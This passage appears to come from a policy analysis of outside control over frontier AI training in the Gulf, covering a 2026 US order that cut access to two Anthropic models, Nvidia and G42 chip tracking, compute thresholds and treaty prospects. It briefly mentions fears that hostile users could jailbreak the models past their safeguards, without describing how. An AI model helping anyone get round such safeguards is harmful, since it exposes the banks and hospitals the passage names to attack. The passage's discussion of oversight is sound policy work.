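Only people in Abu Dhabi could reliably stop the training run in time. An American official who heard about it on the first day would have two days to persuade them, and the European Commission might not know until the model existed. If G42 sold the chatbot only in the Gulf, the EU's duties for model providers would not apply, and the Commission would have no market access to withdraw. Outside control therefore depends on advance notice of a run, which neither the July export rule nor the UAE's law requires.

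### The June order seen from the Gulf

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut off a finished model much faster than anyone could inspect a new one. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order meant to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that officials feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get round their safeguards). The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more filters because Anthropic meant it for general use.

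The order ended through negotiation. Commerce first restored access to Mythos for "trusted partners", which according to Bove were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for security risks and fix them, according to DW. Anthropic also said it would let the government test its frontier models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It hoped this would offer "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination".

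Gulf buyers could draw the less hopeful conclusion that diplomatic ties and investment do not guarantee access to the models. Qatar and the UAE belonged to Pax Silica, and funds from both had invested in Anthropic, but they still lost access. The reported trusted partners were all American. Running the models in a local data centre would not have helped, because the order depended on the user's nationality.

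The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also apply to software that sends requests to a model automatically. If a bank in Riyadh had an AI agent that used Fable 5 to check each suspicious payment, the agent would have stopped working on 13 June. Even after a partial reopening, the bank's American branch could have had trouble if a Saudi engineer there had access to the agent.

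The damage was limited because the order named only two models from one company. A bank that had tested its agent with an older Claude model or an OpenAI model could have switched within hours. The episode is a strong reason to keep a tested backup, but a weaker reason to build a national model from scratch. An open-weight model on local servers would be the safest backup.

The order may also have protected the Gulf. The National reported that at a Pax Silica event that month, Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the group, said Washington had managed the release of its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack. A jailbroken Mythos could have helped criminals break into Gulf banks. But blocking every foreigner was a crude way to prevent that, because it also shut out legitimate users, such as a hospital in Doha. The published accounts mention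 no consultation with the partners the order was meant to protect.

### How the chip deals could help an agreement

If the United States, China and the Gulf states agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations until outside experts had approved the plan, inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of advanced chips are and whether any cluster had spent weeks training a single model. G42 already watches for very large training runs and has promised to track where its chips are and how they are used, which is more than most other data-centre companies have offered.

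Nvidia is also expanding the monitoring of its chips. It announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software checks that each chip is genuine and where it is, so that export officials can audit it, and already runs on more than 100,000 chips, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The requirement should cover HUMAIN when it rents out Nvidia chips, without any new Saudi law.

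Inspectors would need to know what each chip is doing as well as where it is, because a chip that trains a model and a chip that answers customers' questions can sit in the same rack. The records would also have to be frequent and nearly complete. G42's full allowance of chips could pass 10^26 operations in 33 days, so a quarterly report might arrive after the forbidden model was finished. For a limit of 10^25, even monthly reports would be too slow, because the same chips could pass it nine times in a month. If the system missed one chip in ten, the 3,500 untracked chips could pass 10^25 on their own in 33 days.

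Washington can insist on better records because the Abu Dhabi campus will need new chips for years and G42's approval has to be renewed in April 2027. The Commerce Department could make renewal depend on external safety reviews. G42 would have little basis for objecting, since it has already voluntarily promised those reviews.

The idea has some political support. The version of the Paris Call on Government.nl adds "verification" to the areas in which signatories want immediate results, a word that was not in the version Canada published the day before. The Gulf would be a good place to try the idea because its largest AI sites are few and new, and their operators have already accepted foreign oversight. Inspectors could start there more easily than in hundreds of older data centres elsewhere.

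### How they could get in the way

Bilateral deals produce records for one government. Beijing would have little reason to trust a report on Emirati chips that only Washington had seen, and Brussels might also want its own evidence. Sharing the data with an international inspector would solve this, but Emirati ministries would have to let another group of outsiders learn about their computing, and Washington would give up some of the advantage of exclusive access.

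Private terms also make it harder to build a common rule. G42's approval has a public end date, HUMAIN's conditions are secret, and the UAE's health ministry can buy chips with no reporting duty. A developer that dislikes one government's conditions can seek better terms from a neighbouring one. Officials who negotiate each deal separately may trade safety duties for investment without the public knowing. A treaty with one published standard would be fairer and easier to check.

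No such treaty is in sight. The Paris Call had nine state signatories and no enforcement, while US pressure got G42 to give up Huawei equipment within months. Waiting for a treaty would probably leave Gulf training runs without outside control for the next few years. That is a reason to use bilateral deals now, with terms that other governments could later adopt, but it does not justify keeping those terms secret.

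The deals could also make coordination harder by creating more places where companies can develop AI quickly. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In six weeks, G42's 35,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, thirteen times the EU's threshold. Each additional site that can do this puts a company that delays at a greater disadvantage and adds a government that would have to agree to a general pause.

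This worry is easy to overstate. Factories can make only so many advanced chips, so those sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to data centres in Texas. American companies are supposed to run most of the UAE's new computing power under their own safety policies, and G42 has far less experience with frontier models than they do. The Gulf speeds up development mainly by offering money and electricity, which are scarce elsewhere. If American data centres are waiting years for a grid connection, an extra gigawatt of power in Abu Dhabi lets the industry grow faster.

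China's absence is harder to fix. The United States leads Pax Silica and China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, and neither country belongs to the other's group. Of the states covered here, Qatar and the UAE have joined only the American group and Oman only the Chinese one. If the two groups' members develop safety standards separately, a model that passes in one group may count as untested in the other.

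Some forums still include both the United States and China, and the nearest opportunity is probably the G20, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts monitor them. Saudi Arabia is a G20 member and has dealt with American and Chinese AI companies at the same time, so it has a practical interest in rules that both accept. The UAE is only an occasional guest, so a compact might cover HUMAIN but leave out G42, which has more experience of monitoring, unless the hosts invited the UAE to join.

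Even a perfect record of the Gulf's American chips would leave a large gap, because Chinese developers can train models at home on Huawei chips, which neither Nvidia's software nor G42's system can track. Washington could ask Abu Dhabi to accept a limit on training, but Abu Dhabi would have good reason to refuse if Chinese and American companies remained free to exceed it.
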